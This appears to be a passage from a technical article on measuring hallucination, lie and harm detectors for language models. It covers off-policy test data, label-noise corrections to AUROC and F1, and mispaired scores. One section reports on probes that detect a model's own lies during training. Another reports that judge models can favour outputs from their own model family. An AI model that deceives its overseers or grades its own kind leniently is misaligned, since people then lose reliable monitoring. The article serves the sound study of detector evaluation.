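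That inference is too strong. The baseline uses the reference answer, which a detector in operation does not have. If the correct rows contain the reference answer itself, their similarity to it is exactly 1, so the baseline's AUROC is almost bound to be near 1. A detector may reach the same AUROC using different information. Detectors also don't always use an available shortcut. On the legal dataset, the baseline reached 0.89, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, DRIFT, reached only 0.53.

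The paper's more direct test was to replace the responses. DRIFT averages the states of each of four upper layers over the response, then feeds the differences between layers to a logistic regression. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the original setup and 0.62 when the model generated its own responses. The drop fits the Canberra example, but the new run changed several things at once. ChatGPT was instructed to write the hallucinated answers in *HaluEval* (2023), so the new run removed another model's text as well as the answer key. The new responses also needed new labels, and the paper doesn't explain where they came from.

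Even the starting value is uncertain, because the paper gives DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval as 0.96 in the main results, 0.910 in the verification checks and 0.640 in an experiment on transfer between datasets. The direction of the effect is plausible, but 0.34 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

### Whose responses were in the "live" datasets?

*PARALLAX* also states in its introduction that all 22 detectors have AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and presents this as the limit once the artefacts are gone. But in its results table, one method, based on how much the model's states vary across ten new completions of the same prompt, has an AUROC of 0.78, and another has 0.39.

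There is a more basic problem with where the responses came from. The writers of the RAGTruth responses were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three Llama-2 chat models and Mistral-7B, and none of them is among the twelve models in *PARALLAX*. This leaves two possibilities:

- Llama-3.3-70B read the stored RAGTruth responses. The human labels then describe the text, but the test is off-policy, and it is teacher-forced in the usual sense.
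- Llama-3.3-70B wrote new responses. The test is then on-policy, but the human annotators never saw these responses, so their labels describe different text.

Neither version gives aligned rows for Llama-3.3-70B. Pairing new responses with old labels would also push AUROC towards 0.5, because a detector could then predict the labels only from how difficult each prompt is. The method that scored 0.78 may have learned to do this, since it needs only the prompt and the model's new completions.

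*Grounding Probes* gives another reason to doubt that RAGTruth is close to impossible for probes. Its observer models didn't write the responses either, yet a probe trained on their states reached an AUROC near 0.88. The comparison with *PARALLAX* isn't exact, because that probe had 15,090 training responses and the probes in *PARALLAX* had about 400. But it is enough to rule out the corpus itself as the reason for near-chance results.

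The HaluBench results look better, with a mean AUROC of 0.879 for DRIFT across the twelve models, but there are signs that these responses were not live either. Hussain and Kantarcioglu give a single class balance of 250 hallucinated and 250 correct responses, although twelve models answering freely would each make a different number of mistakes. One detector that they say requires an answer in the prompt has an AUROC of 0.97 on this dataset. The text baseline scores 0.77 here, compared with about 0.50 on live data in one of the paper's figures. If all twelve models did read the same stored text, the results support the claim about bad text but do not show whether any of the models reveals its own failures.

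For a new target model, researchers can label that model's own responses. *LUMINA* (2025), which proposes another hallucination detector, uses an extension of the RAGTruth test set for which other researchers collected and annotated responses from Llama-3-8B. Li and colleagues also include RAGTruth, but they use only its task and have their target models write new responses, which GPT-4o-mini labels. An "AUROC on RAGTruth" can therefore refer to different sets of responses, so a report should name the model that wrote the responses as well as the dataset.

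### Lie detectors on a model's own lies

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They study a training method in which a probe flags responses that are probably lies, and a more reliable but more expensive labeller judges them. The probe is a logistic regression on the middle layer's state at the last token of the response.

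Their standard data come from DolusChat, a set of 65,000 prompts. Each prompt has one truthful and one deceptive response that people or leading commercial models wrote in advance. For the on-policy version, they had the model they were training write both responses, and kept only those that a judge model verified. They then varied the source of both the probe's training data and the responses they applied the probe to.

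| Probe trained on | Probe applied to | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written | Pre-written | Lowest for both the 8B and the 70B model |
| Pre-written | Model's own | Highest; above 50% for the 8B model at high recall |
| Model's own | Pre-written | Close to the highest for the 70B model |
| Model's own | Model's own | Low for the 70B model, up to a recall of 0.9 |

With pre-written data on both sides, the probe's AUROC was above 0.98 for every model tested. On the models' own responses, AUROC fell and the false positive rate rose sharply, so the result on pre-written data alone would have been misleading. If one response in ten is a lie and the probe has a recall of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.5, its F1 is 0.31, compared with 0.18 for flagging every response.

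Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the pre-written responses are easier because they are shorter and contain fewer failures to follow instructions. They recommend training the probe on the model's own responses if the probe will be applied to such responses. Despite the mismatch, the share of undetected lies after training was similar in all four conditions for the 70B model, within noise.

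About 90% of the prompts yielded a verified pair. The missing 10% are unlikely to be a random sample, because on those prompts the model did not lie or tell the truth as asked, or the judge could not confirm that it had. Suppose a probe scores the lie above the truth in 98% of the verified pairs but performs at chance on the missing ones. Its success rate over all prompts would be 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 93.2%. If its performance on the missing pairs is unknown, the overall rate could be anywhere from 88.2% to 98.2%.

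Using prompts that asked for a lie was another compromise, which is why Hollinsworth and colleagues call the data "not strictly on-policy". A model may be in a different state when it lies on request than when it misleads someone unprompted, and it is doubtful whether a requested falsehood counts as deception. Still, the experiment shows that changing only the writer of the responses can make a good probe raise many false alarms.

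### Scores from ten samples, labels from an eleventh

Some detectors estimate how uncertain a model is by asking it the same question repeatedly. *The Illusion of Progress*, a 2025 re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, uses a common method. It computes the uncertainty score from ten samples drawn at a temperature of 1.0, but labels a single "best answer" drawn at 0.1. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are, and low values favour the most likely answer.

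Semantic entropy is one such score. The detector groups the ten samples by meaning and computes H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each group. H is zero if all samples have the same meaning and grows as they spread over more groups.

This is legitimate if the product works the same way, showing users the answer generated at temperature 0.1 and drawing the ten samples in the background as part of the detector, even though it seems to break the requirement that the detector compute each score from the labelled response. The samples and the answer must come from the same model and prompt, and the claim must be about errors in the answer shown. If users see answers generated at temperature 1.0, the labels apply to a different kind of response from the one users see.

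The difference can be large. At temperature T, a model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. If a single token decides between two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1.0, the more likely answer has a probability of 0.6¹⁰/(0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) = 0.98 at temperature 0.1. Suppose the company asks its chatbot 100 questions. At temperature 1.0, the chatbot is always right on 50 of them, has a 0.6 probability of being right on 40, and has a 0.6 probability of being wrong on the remaining 10. The entropy at that temperature, calculated from exact probabilities instead of ten samples, is 0 for the 50 certain questions and 0.67 for the 50 uncertain ones.

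| Labelled answer | Wrong answers (expected, rounded) | AUROC | F1 from flagging the 50 uncertain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 22 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 11 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

The scores are the same in both rows of the table. F1 falls by more than 40% because the chatbot usually gets the 40 questions right at the low temperature, so most of the flags on them are false alarms.

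Semantic entropy gives every answer to the same question the same score, as does a scorer that sees only the prompt. Other sampling methods can score those answers differently. As Li and colleagues explain, SelfCheckGPT checks whether the samples support or contradict the main response, so its score depends on which answer the user received.

### Replies in the user's turn

Even a genuine response can be a poor test if the detector receives it in a different format from the one used in operation. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the guard for Russian and English that Oblakov and colleagues built, takes a dialogue with each message labelled as user or assistant. In operation, it receives the user's request, then the chatbot's reply as an assistant turn, with an instruction to judge the reply. But for all the published response results, the evaluation code passed an empty user turn and then the reply as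 a second user turn. The guard did not receive the request, and its instruction was to judge a user's "request/attempt".

Oblakov and colleagues disclose the mismatch and check its effect on one English benchmark, Aegis-2.0. Switching to the deployment format lowered macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe responses, from 0.807 to 0.799. The small drop is reassuring for Aegis-2.0, but many individual verdicts could still have changed, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

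A few changed verdicts affect F1 more when harmful replies are rare. One of Oblakov and colleagues' Russian test sets has 945 replies, of which only 61 are harmful. The same guard had an F1 of 0.756 on these replies with one version of the evaluation software and 0.671 with another. The lower value came from 15 more false alarms and one more miss, a net change equal to 1.7% of the rows. If the reply format changed verdicts on that scale, the effect on F1 could be just as large. Oblakov and colleagues did not measure the effect of reply format on this test set or on the 156 Russian dialogues they reserved for the final test.

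### When natural failures are too rare

The best argument for off-policy data is that a good model may not fail often enough to test a detector. About 42 of GPT-4's 961 responses in the RAGTruth question-answering data contained hallucinations. At that rate, a team would have to label around 2,300 responses to get 100 positives. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 responses, getting 100 positives would take about a million labels. For strategic deception, there may be no confirmed natural examples.

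Off-policy positives let a team test such a detector before the first real failure, and they can include kinds of failure that the target model has not yet shown. They also allow controlled comparisons, such as between a truthful and a deceptive response to the same prompt. Without them, the team would have no estimate of recall, which is hard to justify for a detector about to be deployed.

It is better to take both classes from the same writers, so that a detector cannot succeed by recognising a tester's style. The AUROC then measures how well the detector recognises bad text by those writers.

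The chatbot's own harmless responses are still useful because they are plentiful even when failures are rare. The company can run the guard on several thousand of them at its chosen threshold to measure the on-policy false positive rate. It can report recall on the off-policy positives separately, along with their source. Computing one AUROC or F1 from both sets of responses would let the difference between writers affect the score again. As real failures turn up, the company can add them to a small on-policy set and check whether the guard catches them as often as it caught the off-policy positives.

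## How wrong can the labels be before the metrics mislead?

A label can be wrong even when it refers to the right response from the right model. Annotators misread long documents, word-matching rules reject correct answers, and judge models make mistakes. Labels can also be wrong in datasets of hallucinations that a model was instructed to produce. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may ignore the instruction, and that the supposedly correct answers may contain natural errors.

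How much label errors matter depends on how many there are and whether they are related to the detector's scores. Unrelated errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 by a predictable amount, while related errors can raise or lower it.

### When the errors are unrelated to the scores

Let a be the share of rows labelled positive that are really negative, b the share of rows labelled negative that are really positive, and A the AUROC with correct labels. Assume that within each true class, mislabelled and correctly labelled rows have the same score distribution. A random pair of one row labelled positive and one labelled negative then falls into one of four cases.

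| Labelled positive is really | Labelled negative is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| negative | negative | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| positive | positive | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| negative | positive | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives

observed AUROC = ½ + (1 − a − b)(A − ½)

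With a true AUROC of 0.90, a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, the observed AUROC is 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.84.

The formula comes from *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015), which is about training. The factor (1 − a − b) is the same for every detector, so as long as a + b is below 1, the scores that maximise AUROC on the faulty labels also maximise it on correct ones. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits the 2015 paper with showing this first.

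For the same reason, unrelated errors don't favour one detector over another. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) calls the AUROC in this case noisy but unbiased. The ranking of detectors is unbiased, but the AUROC values are too close to 0.5. The gaps between detectors also shrink. If a + b is 0.5, a gap of 0.04 becomes 0.02, and telling the two detectors apart takes roughly four times as many rows.

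The quantities a and b depend on the base rate as well as on the labeller's error rates. Consider a judge that mislabels 5% of the real positives and 5% of the real negatives. When half the rows are really positive, a and b are both 0.05, and a true AUROC of 0.90 appears as 0.86. When only 5% are really positive, half the rows labelled positive are really negative, so a is 0.50. With b at 0.003, the same true AUROC appears as 0.70. When the judge makes errors, therefore, even the observed AUROC depends on the base rate.

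### The same errors in F1

Suppose the labeller marks 400 of 1,000 rows positive and the other 600 negative, again with a = 0.10 and b = 0.05. At its threshold, the detector flags 80% of the real positives and 10% of the real negatives.

| Label | Truth | Rows | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 360 | 288 |
| positive | negative | 40 | 4 |
| negative | positive | 30 | 24 |
| negative | negative | 570 | 57 |

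The detector's F1 is 0.818 when measured against the truth (312 true positives, 61 false positives and 78 false negatives) but 0.755 when measured against the labels (292, 81 and 108). The 24 real failures that the detector caught but the labeller missed count as false positives in the second calculation.

Unlike AUROC, F1 can also rise because of unrelated errors. Suppose 200 of 4,000 responses are harmful and the labeller mislabels 5% of each class. It misses 10 harmful responses and labels 190 harmless ones as harmful, so it labels 380 responses as harmful in total. A detector that flags everything has a true F1 of 0.095 but scores 0.174 against these labels.

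### When the errors follow the scores

In the ten-row example, the guard missed the harmful r6 and wrongly flagged the harmless r7. If the labeller makes the same two mistakes, calling r6 harmless and r7 harmful, all four labelled positives outscore all six labelled negatives. AUROC rises from 0.917 to 1.0 and F1 from 0.75 to 1.0. Flipping one randomly chosen label in each class would lower AUROC to 0.743 on average, the value the formula gives for a = 1/4 and b = 1/6.

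This can happen even if the labeller doesn't copy the detector, as long as some property of the responses affects both the scores and the label errors. Santilli and colleagues call this a mutual bias and show that it can change the ranking of detectors as well as their AUROCs. It can also lower an AUROC, as with the faulty prompt-injection label that pushed Jev's far below 0.5.

### Word-overlap labels and long answers

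*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much the choice of labeller changes the reported AUROC of hallucination detectors. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. Each answer received two labels. One came from GPT-4o-mini, which compared the answer with a reference answer. The other came from ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, and was positive (a hallucination) if the overlap was below 0.3.

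ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two ratios. This mean is also called an F1, but it compares two texts and is unrelated to the detector's F1.

One of the paper's examples asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model gave that year in a twelve-word sentence. The one matching word is 1/12 of the answer and all of the reference, so the overlap is 2/13, or 0.15, and the answer is labeled "hallucination". With a one-word reference, any correct answer longer than five words gets this label. The wrong answer "23 episodes", however, passes as correct because its overlap with the reference "24 episodes" is 0.5.

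The next table compares AUROCs from the zero-shot setting, in which the prompt contained no example answers. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's tokens are, on average, under the model. EigenScore measures how much the model's internal states vary across several sampled answers.

| Model and dataset | Detector | Word-overlap labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NQ-Open | Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
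| Mistral, NQ-Open | EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | Perplexity | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | Length-normalised entropy | 0.521 | 0.605 |

The paper's abstract reports performance drops of up to 45.9%. That figure comes from the first row, where the fall from 0.852 to 0.584 is divided by the lower value. Most readers would understand a drop as relative to the starting value, which gives 31%. AUROC rose in 8 of the 36 zero-shot comparisons of the six main detectors. Rises are expected wherever the word-overlap errors had mostly acted as noise, because noise pulls AUROC towards 0.5 and better labels remove some of it.

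Unrelated errors can't explain the drops. The factor (1 − a − b) would have to be 4.2 to turn a true AUROC of 0.584 into an observed 0.852, and it can't exceed 1. The models' accuracy limits the factor further. For Mistral on NQ-Open, word overlap marked 92.2% of the answers as hallucinations, while the judge marked 61.0%. If the judge was correct, word overlap wrongly marked at least 31.2% of all answers as hallucinations, so a was at least 31.2/92.2, or 0.34. Unrelated errors at that rate would have reduced perplexity's AUROC from 0.584 to 0.556 or less.

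The likely shared cause is response length. Word overlap penalises long answers whether or not they are correct, and many detectors score long answers differently from short ones. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.89 for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama. Length alone beat all six detectors on Mistral's NQ-Open answers with word-overlap labels, but its AUROC fell to 0.634 with the judge's labels. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, without changing their content, raised AUROC with word-overlap labels from 0.852 to as much as 0.964.

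Showing the models five example answers reduced the problem. Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open rose from 7.8% to 20.9% according to word overlap, presumably because the examples taught the model to answer in the short format of the references. According to the judge, its accuracy fell slightly, from 39.0% to 35.8%. Perplexity's AUROC was still much higher with word-overlap labels (0.804) than with the judge's (0.632).

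Perplexity is a slightly odd choice for the headline result. For Mistral, its correlation with answer length was −0.42, so it should have given low scores to the long answers that word overlap marks as hallucinations, and its AUROC should have been below 0.5. But the paper reports no detector AUROC below 0.5. The evaluation may have reversed any score that ranked answers in the wrong order. If so, it used the test labels to choose the direction of the detector that got 0.852.

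Santilli and colleagues independently found the same pattern using seven ways of labelling answers, eight detectors, four models and four datasets. One of their detectors multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and because each probability is below 1, longer answers automatically look less certain. Ranking answers by length alone was competitive with real detectors under most word-overlap and similarity labels but came last under labels from judge models.

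Length can still be a legitimate signal. When the judge provided the labels and the prompt included five example answers, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713, slightly below semantic entropy's 0.732. Wrong answers did tend to be longer, but word-overlap labels exaggerated the difference.

### How good were the judge's labels?

*The Illusion of Progress* uses a human study to support treating GPT-4o-mini as the better labeller in this comparison. Three volunteers judged each of 200 Mistral answers from NQ-Open. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.799, which indicates good agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect). Measured against their consensus, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 0.736, a recall of 0.957 and an agreement of 0.723. Word overlap had the same recall, but a precision of 0.401 and an agreement of 0.142.

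If "agreement" again means Cohen's kappa, these figures fit one set of counts. In that set, the volunteers called 70 of the 200 answers hallucinations, and the judge and word overlap each flagged 67 of those 70. The judge also flagged 24 of the correct answers, and word overlap flagged 100 of them.

| Labeller | Labelled positive | Wrong among them (a) | Labelled negative | Wrong among them (b) |
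|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91 | 24 (0.26) | 109 | 3 (0.03) |
| Word overlap | 167 | 100 (0.60) | 33 | 3 (0.09) |

The judge is clearly better than word overlap on this sample, but about a quarter of its positive labels are wrong. If its error rates held for all 3,610 answers and the errors were unrelated to the scores, perplexity's 0.584 would correspond to a true AUROC of 0.62. But there is no good reason to expect those rates to hold, because the researchers oversampled answers on which the judge and word overlap disagreed. The sample helps show which labeller is right when they conflict, but it doesn't measure how often either is wrong overall, and it covers only one model and one dataset.

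The study also counted refusals as hallucinations, in both the judge's labels and the volunteers'. A model that refuses to answer hasn't made anything up, so a detector could raise its score just by recognising refusals. This hardly matters for Mistral's zero-shot answers on NQ-Open, where only 72 were refusals. But Llama refused 692 NQ-Open questions when shown example answers, and those refusals make up about 27% of the positives in that test.

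### What a human-checked subsample can establish

Human labels on a random subsample can be used to estimate a and b for a particular dataset. Suppose a judge has labelled 400 of 4,000 responses positive and the other 3,600 negative. Annotators check 200 random responses from each group without seeing the judge's labels or the detector's scores, and find 20 wrong labels among the positives and 10 among the negatives. The estimates are a = 0.10 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.15) and b = 0.05 (0.03 to 0.09).

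If the errors are unrelated to the scores, inverting the formula corrects the AUROC:

A = ½ + (observed AUROC − ½) / (1 − a − b)

An observed 0.84 becomes 0.90, with a range of about 0.88 to 0.93 from the uncertainty in a and b alone. Menon and colleagues give the matching correction for the rates behind F1. With R for the recall and F for the false positive rate measured against the faulty labels,

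true recall = [(1 − b)R − aF] / (1 − a − b)

true false positive rate = [(1 − a)F − bR] / (1 − a − b)

In the 1,000-row example, R is 292/400 = 0.73 and F is 81/600 = 0.135, and the formulas return the true rates of 0.80 and 0.10. The true base rate, 0.39 here, is (1 − a) times the labelled base rate plus b times one minus the labelled base rate. The two true rates and the true base rate together give the F1 of 0.818.

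The subsample can also be used to test whether the judge's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. If they are unrelated, the 20 actually negative responses that the judge called positive should score no higher or lower than the 190 it labelled correctly, and an AUROC computed between the two groups should be about 0.5. With so few errors, chance alone produces values from about 0.37 to 0.63, so the test detects only a strong relation. The same comparison among the actually positive responses would have only ten errors.

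If the test fails, the correction no longer applies, but the human labels can still give an AUROC directly. Each checked row must be weighted by the number of rows it represents, which is 2 if the judge labelled it positive and 18 if the judge labelled it negative. The ten failures that the judge missed represent 180 rows, and the failures it labelled correctly represent 360. The judge therefore misses about a third of all real failures, even though only 5% of its negative labels are wrong. Those ten responses also carry a third of the positive class's weight in the AUROC. This estimate requires no assumption about the errors, but its interval will be wide unless the annotators check many more of the rows that the judge labelled negative.

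An agreement figure alone isn't enough to work out a and b. In *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, a weighted panel of three judge models reached a kappa of 0.55 with human annotators. Many combinations of a and b would produce that kappa, and they would distort AUROC by different amounts. a and b also don't carry over from one dataset to another, because they change with the base rate. Santilli and colleagues, who compared their labels with human judgements of 450 answers, recommend rechecking a judge against human annotations for each new task or dataset.

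### When the judge and the detector are related

A detector and a judge built from the same family of models may share training data and therefore blind spots. In the extreme case, shown by the ten-row example with r6 and r7, they make exactly the same mistakes. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model as both the judge and part of the detector would probably correlate their errors and inflate the detector's AUROC, although the effect stays limited if the judge is rarely wrong. They expect this effect but don't measure it.

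Most recent evidence addresses the related question of whether judges are lenient towards responses from models in their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for response quality and found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their family. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own responses, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower.

Later results are more mixed. *CAREBench* found no strong tendency for judges to report fewer failures for models from their own family. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that some apparent self-preference is ordinary error, because a judge that couldn't answer a question also struggles to grade answers to it. It therefore measures how much more often a judge favours its own bad answer than a similarly bad one from a comparable model.

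In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models graded selections from a shared pool of story constraints, so writing style couldn't reveal who had made each selection. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Scores rose when a selection was labelled as the judge's own and fell when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had made it. The risk of self-preference may therefore be smaller if the labelling prompt doesn't name the model that wrote the response.

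This kind of leniency would inflate a detector's AUROC if the detector shared it, because the judge would label some of its family's failures as harmless and the detector would give those same responses low scores. This effect is plausible, but these studies don't show how large it is. Using a judge from a different family is a sensible precaution, though the judge and detector may still share a preference for a certain length or style.

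A trained detector can learn the judge's errors even when the models involved come from different families. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct (the method is not the probe of the same name in *PARALLAX*). GPT-4o labelled the answers for both training and testing, and the AUROC reached 0.94 for Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA. If GPT-4o tends to reject a certain kind of correct answer, the probe can learn to reject it too, and those rejections will match the test labels and raise the AUROC. Chen and colleagues found that errors in training labels significantly harm hallucination detectors when they depend on the content of the example, but not when they are random. They could measure this harm because humans had verified their test labels. If the test labels had come from the same faulty source as the training labels, some of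 the learned mistakes would have counted as correct detections.

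## What happens when scores are attached to the wrong rows?

A company can report a wrong AUROC even if it has a correct label and a correct score for every response. The labels usually come from an annotation file and the scores from a separate run of the guard, so code has to match them. If that code matches them incorrectly, the metrics compare the guard's score for one response with the label for another.

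In the table below, every score from the ten-row example has moved down by one row, and r10's score has gone to r1.

| Row | Label | Own score | Score after the shift | Flag at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.30 | no |
| r2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.92 | yes |
| r3 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.15 | no |
| r4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.41 | no |
| r5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.81 | yes |
| r6 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.08 | no |
| r7 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.35 | no |
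| r8 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.58 | yes |
| r9 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 | no |
| r10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.67 | yes |

Only 4 of the 24 positive-negative pairs are now in the right order, so AUROC falls from 0.917 to 0.167. All four flags are now on harmless responses, so F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.

The 0.167 depends on the row order. Each positive row in this table happens to follow a negative one, so the shift gives all four positives a negative row's score. If the file listed the four positives first, the same shift would give an AUROC of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.50. Moving the scores down by two rows in the original order gives an AUROC of 0.667 and an F1 of 0.75, the same F1 as the correct table. Over all possible shuffles, AUROC averages 0.5, because a positive row and a negative row are equally likely to receive the higher of two scores.

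If rows exchange scores only with other rows of the same class, AUROC and F1 stay the same, but anyone who reads the guard's worst mistakes will be reading the wrong responses.

### Results that come back in another order

Developers often run a judge model through a batch interface, which takes a file of requests and returns the results within a day at half the usual price. OpenAI's *Batch API* guide warns that the output lines may not follow the order of the input lines, and tells developers to match them by custom_id, an identifier the developer gives each request. Anthropic's *Batch processing* guide doesn't guarantee the order either, and the sample output in both guides lists the second request's result first. Anthropic's *Retrieve Message Batch results* reference page also tells developers to match by identifier, and Microsoft gives the same warning about order for OpenAI models on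 its own cloud.

Even if the order were preserved, a failed request could shift the scores after it. OpenAI writes failures to a separate error file, so the output file is shorter than the input. Suppose the request for r3 fails and the code matches the other nine scores to the labels in order from the top. Rows r3 to r9 then each get the next row's score, and AUROC on the first nine rows is 0.5.

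The returned order may not be random. In *strange cyclical pattern in output tokens* (2025), a question on Microsoft's support forum, a user found that output lengths followed a pattern that reset every 100 requests. A Microsoft moderator replied that the service completes requests in whatever order its workers finish, and that plots against line number often show such trends. If position in the file depends on length, and refusals are shorter than harmful answers, matching by position could produce an AUROC well above or below 0.5.

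### Evaluation on several processors

A similar problem arises when the company runs the guard on its own hardware. To save time, the code splits the rows among several processes and joins their outputs at the end. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the distributed sampler assigns rows to the processes and shuffles them by default.

Turning off shuffling doesn't restore the row order. With n processes, each one takes every n-th row, according to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *DistributedSampler*. If the number of rows isn't divisible by n, the sampler first repeats rows until it is. With ten rows and three processes, it repeats r1 and r2 to make twelve. The first process scores r1, r4, r7 and r10, the second scores r2, r5, r8 and r1, and the third scores r3, r6, r9 and r2.

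| What the code does with the twelve scores | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Puts them back in order and drops the repeats | 0.917 | 0.75 |
| Joins the three lists, keeps the first ten scores and pairs them with the label file | 0.438 | 0.25 |
| Collects each score together with its label but keeps the repeats | 0.943 | 0.80 |

In the last case every pairing is correct, but two easy rows count twice in the guard's favor. PyTorch's *Allow drop_last option in DistributedSampler*, which describes a change to the sampler, notes that repeats can distort validation accuracy in this way. The change introduced an option to drop the last rows instead of adding extra ones, but this is no better for a test set because r10 would then have no score.

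Hugging Face's *Quicktour* of Accelerate, a library for running PyTorch code on several processors, recommends the function gather_for_metrics, which collects predictions and labels together and removes the repeats at the end. If the dataset has no known length, the function returns everything and logs an instruction for the user to drop the remainder. A user ran into this in *The used dataset had no length, returning gathered tensors*. MMEval's *Using Distributed Evaluation* has the developer supply the true number of rows so that the repeats can be removed.

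A few repeated rows hardly matter in a test set of several thousand, unless positives are very rare. Loading errors can repeat many more. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, two loading processes each read the whole data stream, so every item appears twice. Duplicating every row leaves AUROC and F1 unchanged, but a confidence interval computed from the doubled count is too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. When the example divides the stream correctly between the two processes, items 3, 4, 5 and 6 arrive out of order, as 3, 5, 4, 6.

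### Identifiers that match too much

Matching by identifier fails if several responses share the same identifier. This can happen when labels and scores are joined by prompt, which is an easy mistake because the prompt appears in both files. The three prompts used earlier have four responses each, of which 3, 1 and 0 are harmful. A perfect guard that scores every harmful response 1 and every harmless one 0 would have an AUROC and F1 of 1. Joining by prompt pairs each label with all four scores for its prompt, which produces 48 rows instead of 12 and lowers the AUROC to 0.72 and the F1 to 0.625.

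The extra rows make this mistake easy to notice. It is harder to notice when the code stores scores in a lookup table keyed by prompt, because the final table still has 12 rows. Each new score for a prompt overwrites the previous one, so all four responses to that prompt get the last response's score.

Blank identifiers cause the same trouble, because a program that joined on them would match every score to every label. In *Batch API custom_id does not support UUID?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports a batch that ran without validation errors but came back with blank identifiers. The thread doesn't settle the cause, and OpenAI may have since fixed the problem.

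An identifier can also be unique and still refer to two different texts. Suppose annotators label the chatbot's responses, and an engineer later reruns the chatbot and saves the new responses under the old identifiers before running the guard. Every identifier matches, but the guard's scores for the new responses are compared with labels for the old ones. If half of 100 prompts never produce a harmful response and the other half produce one 80% of the time, a perfect guard would have an expected AUROC of about 0.83 and an F1 of about 0.80. A mediocre guard could get the same results on correctly matched data, so the numbers alone don't reveal the fault.

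The last kind of mismatch is between the unit that is scored and the unit that is labeled. HaloGuard 2.0 outputs a probability at every token, so it produces hundreds of scores for one response. If the code copies the response's label to each token, the harmless opening of a harmful response is labeled harmful too. Suppose a harmful response has 100 tokens and turns harmful at the 61st. A guard that flags every token from the 61st on, and flags nothing in harmless responses, gets a token-level AUROC of only 0.70 and an F1 of 0.57. Long responses also count for more than short ones because they have more tokens. The same problems arise when the code copies a conversation's label to each of its turns.

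The remedy is to reduce the token scores to one score per response before the join, using the same rule the guard uses in operation. Taking the maximum is common, but it tends to give longer responses higher scores because they have more tokens.

### When only some scores are misplaced

Complete mispairing often produces an AUROC near 0.5, which makes people look for a bug. Partial mispairing is more dangerous because it is easier to miss. Suppose a random share m of the rows receive a score drawn from the whole pool of scores, and the rest keep their own. Let A be the AUROC with correct pairing and p the base rate. A random pair of one positive and one negative row has four possibilities.

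1. Both rows keep their own scores, with probability (1 − m)². The positive scores higher with probability A.
2. Only the negative row has a drawn score, with probability m(1 − m). The drawn score came from a positive row with probability p, which makes the comparison even, and otherwise from a negative row. The positive therefore scores higher with probability p/2 + (1 − p)A.
3. Only the positive row has a drawn score, again with probability m(1 − m). By the same reasoning, it scores higher with probability pA + (1 − p)/2.
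4. Both rows have drawn scores, with probability m², and the chance is ½.

The values in the second and third cases add up to A + ½, so p cancels, and the total simplifies to

expected AUROC = ½ + (1 − m)(A − ½)

This formula has the same form as the one for label errors unrelated to the scores, except that m doesn't change with the base rate. With A = 0.90 and 30% of the scores misplaced, AUROC is 0.78. With 5% misplaced, it is 0.88. That drop would be easy to miss in a test with 100 positive and 100 negative rows, where the 95% interval around 0.90 is about ±0.04.

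The formula assumes that misplaced scores come from the whole pool. Errors confined to one prompt or one part of the file can do less damage, because each affected row gets the score of a similar row. A systematic shift can do more damage.

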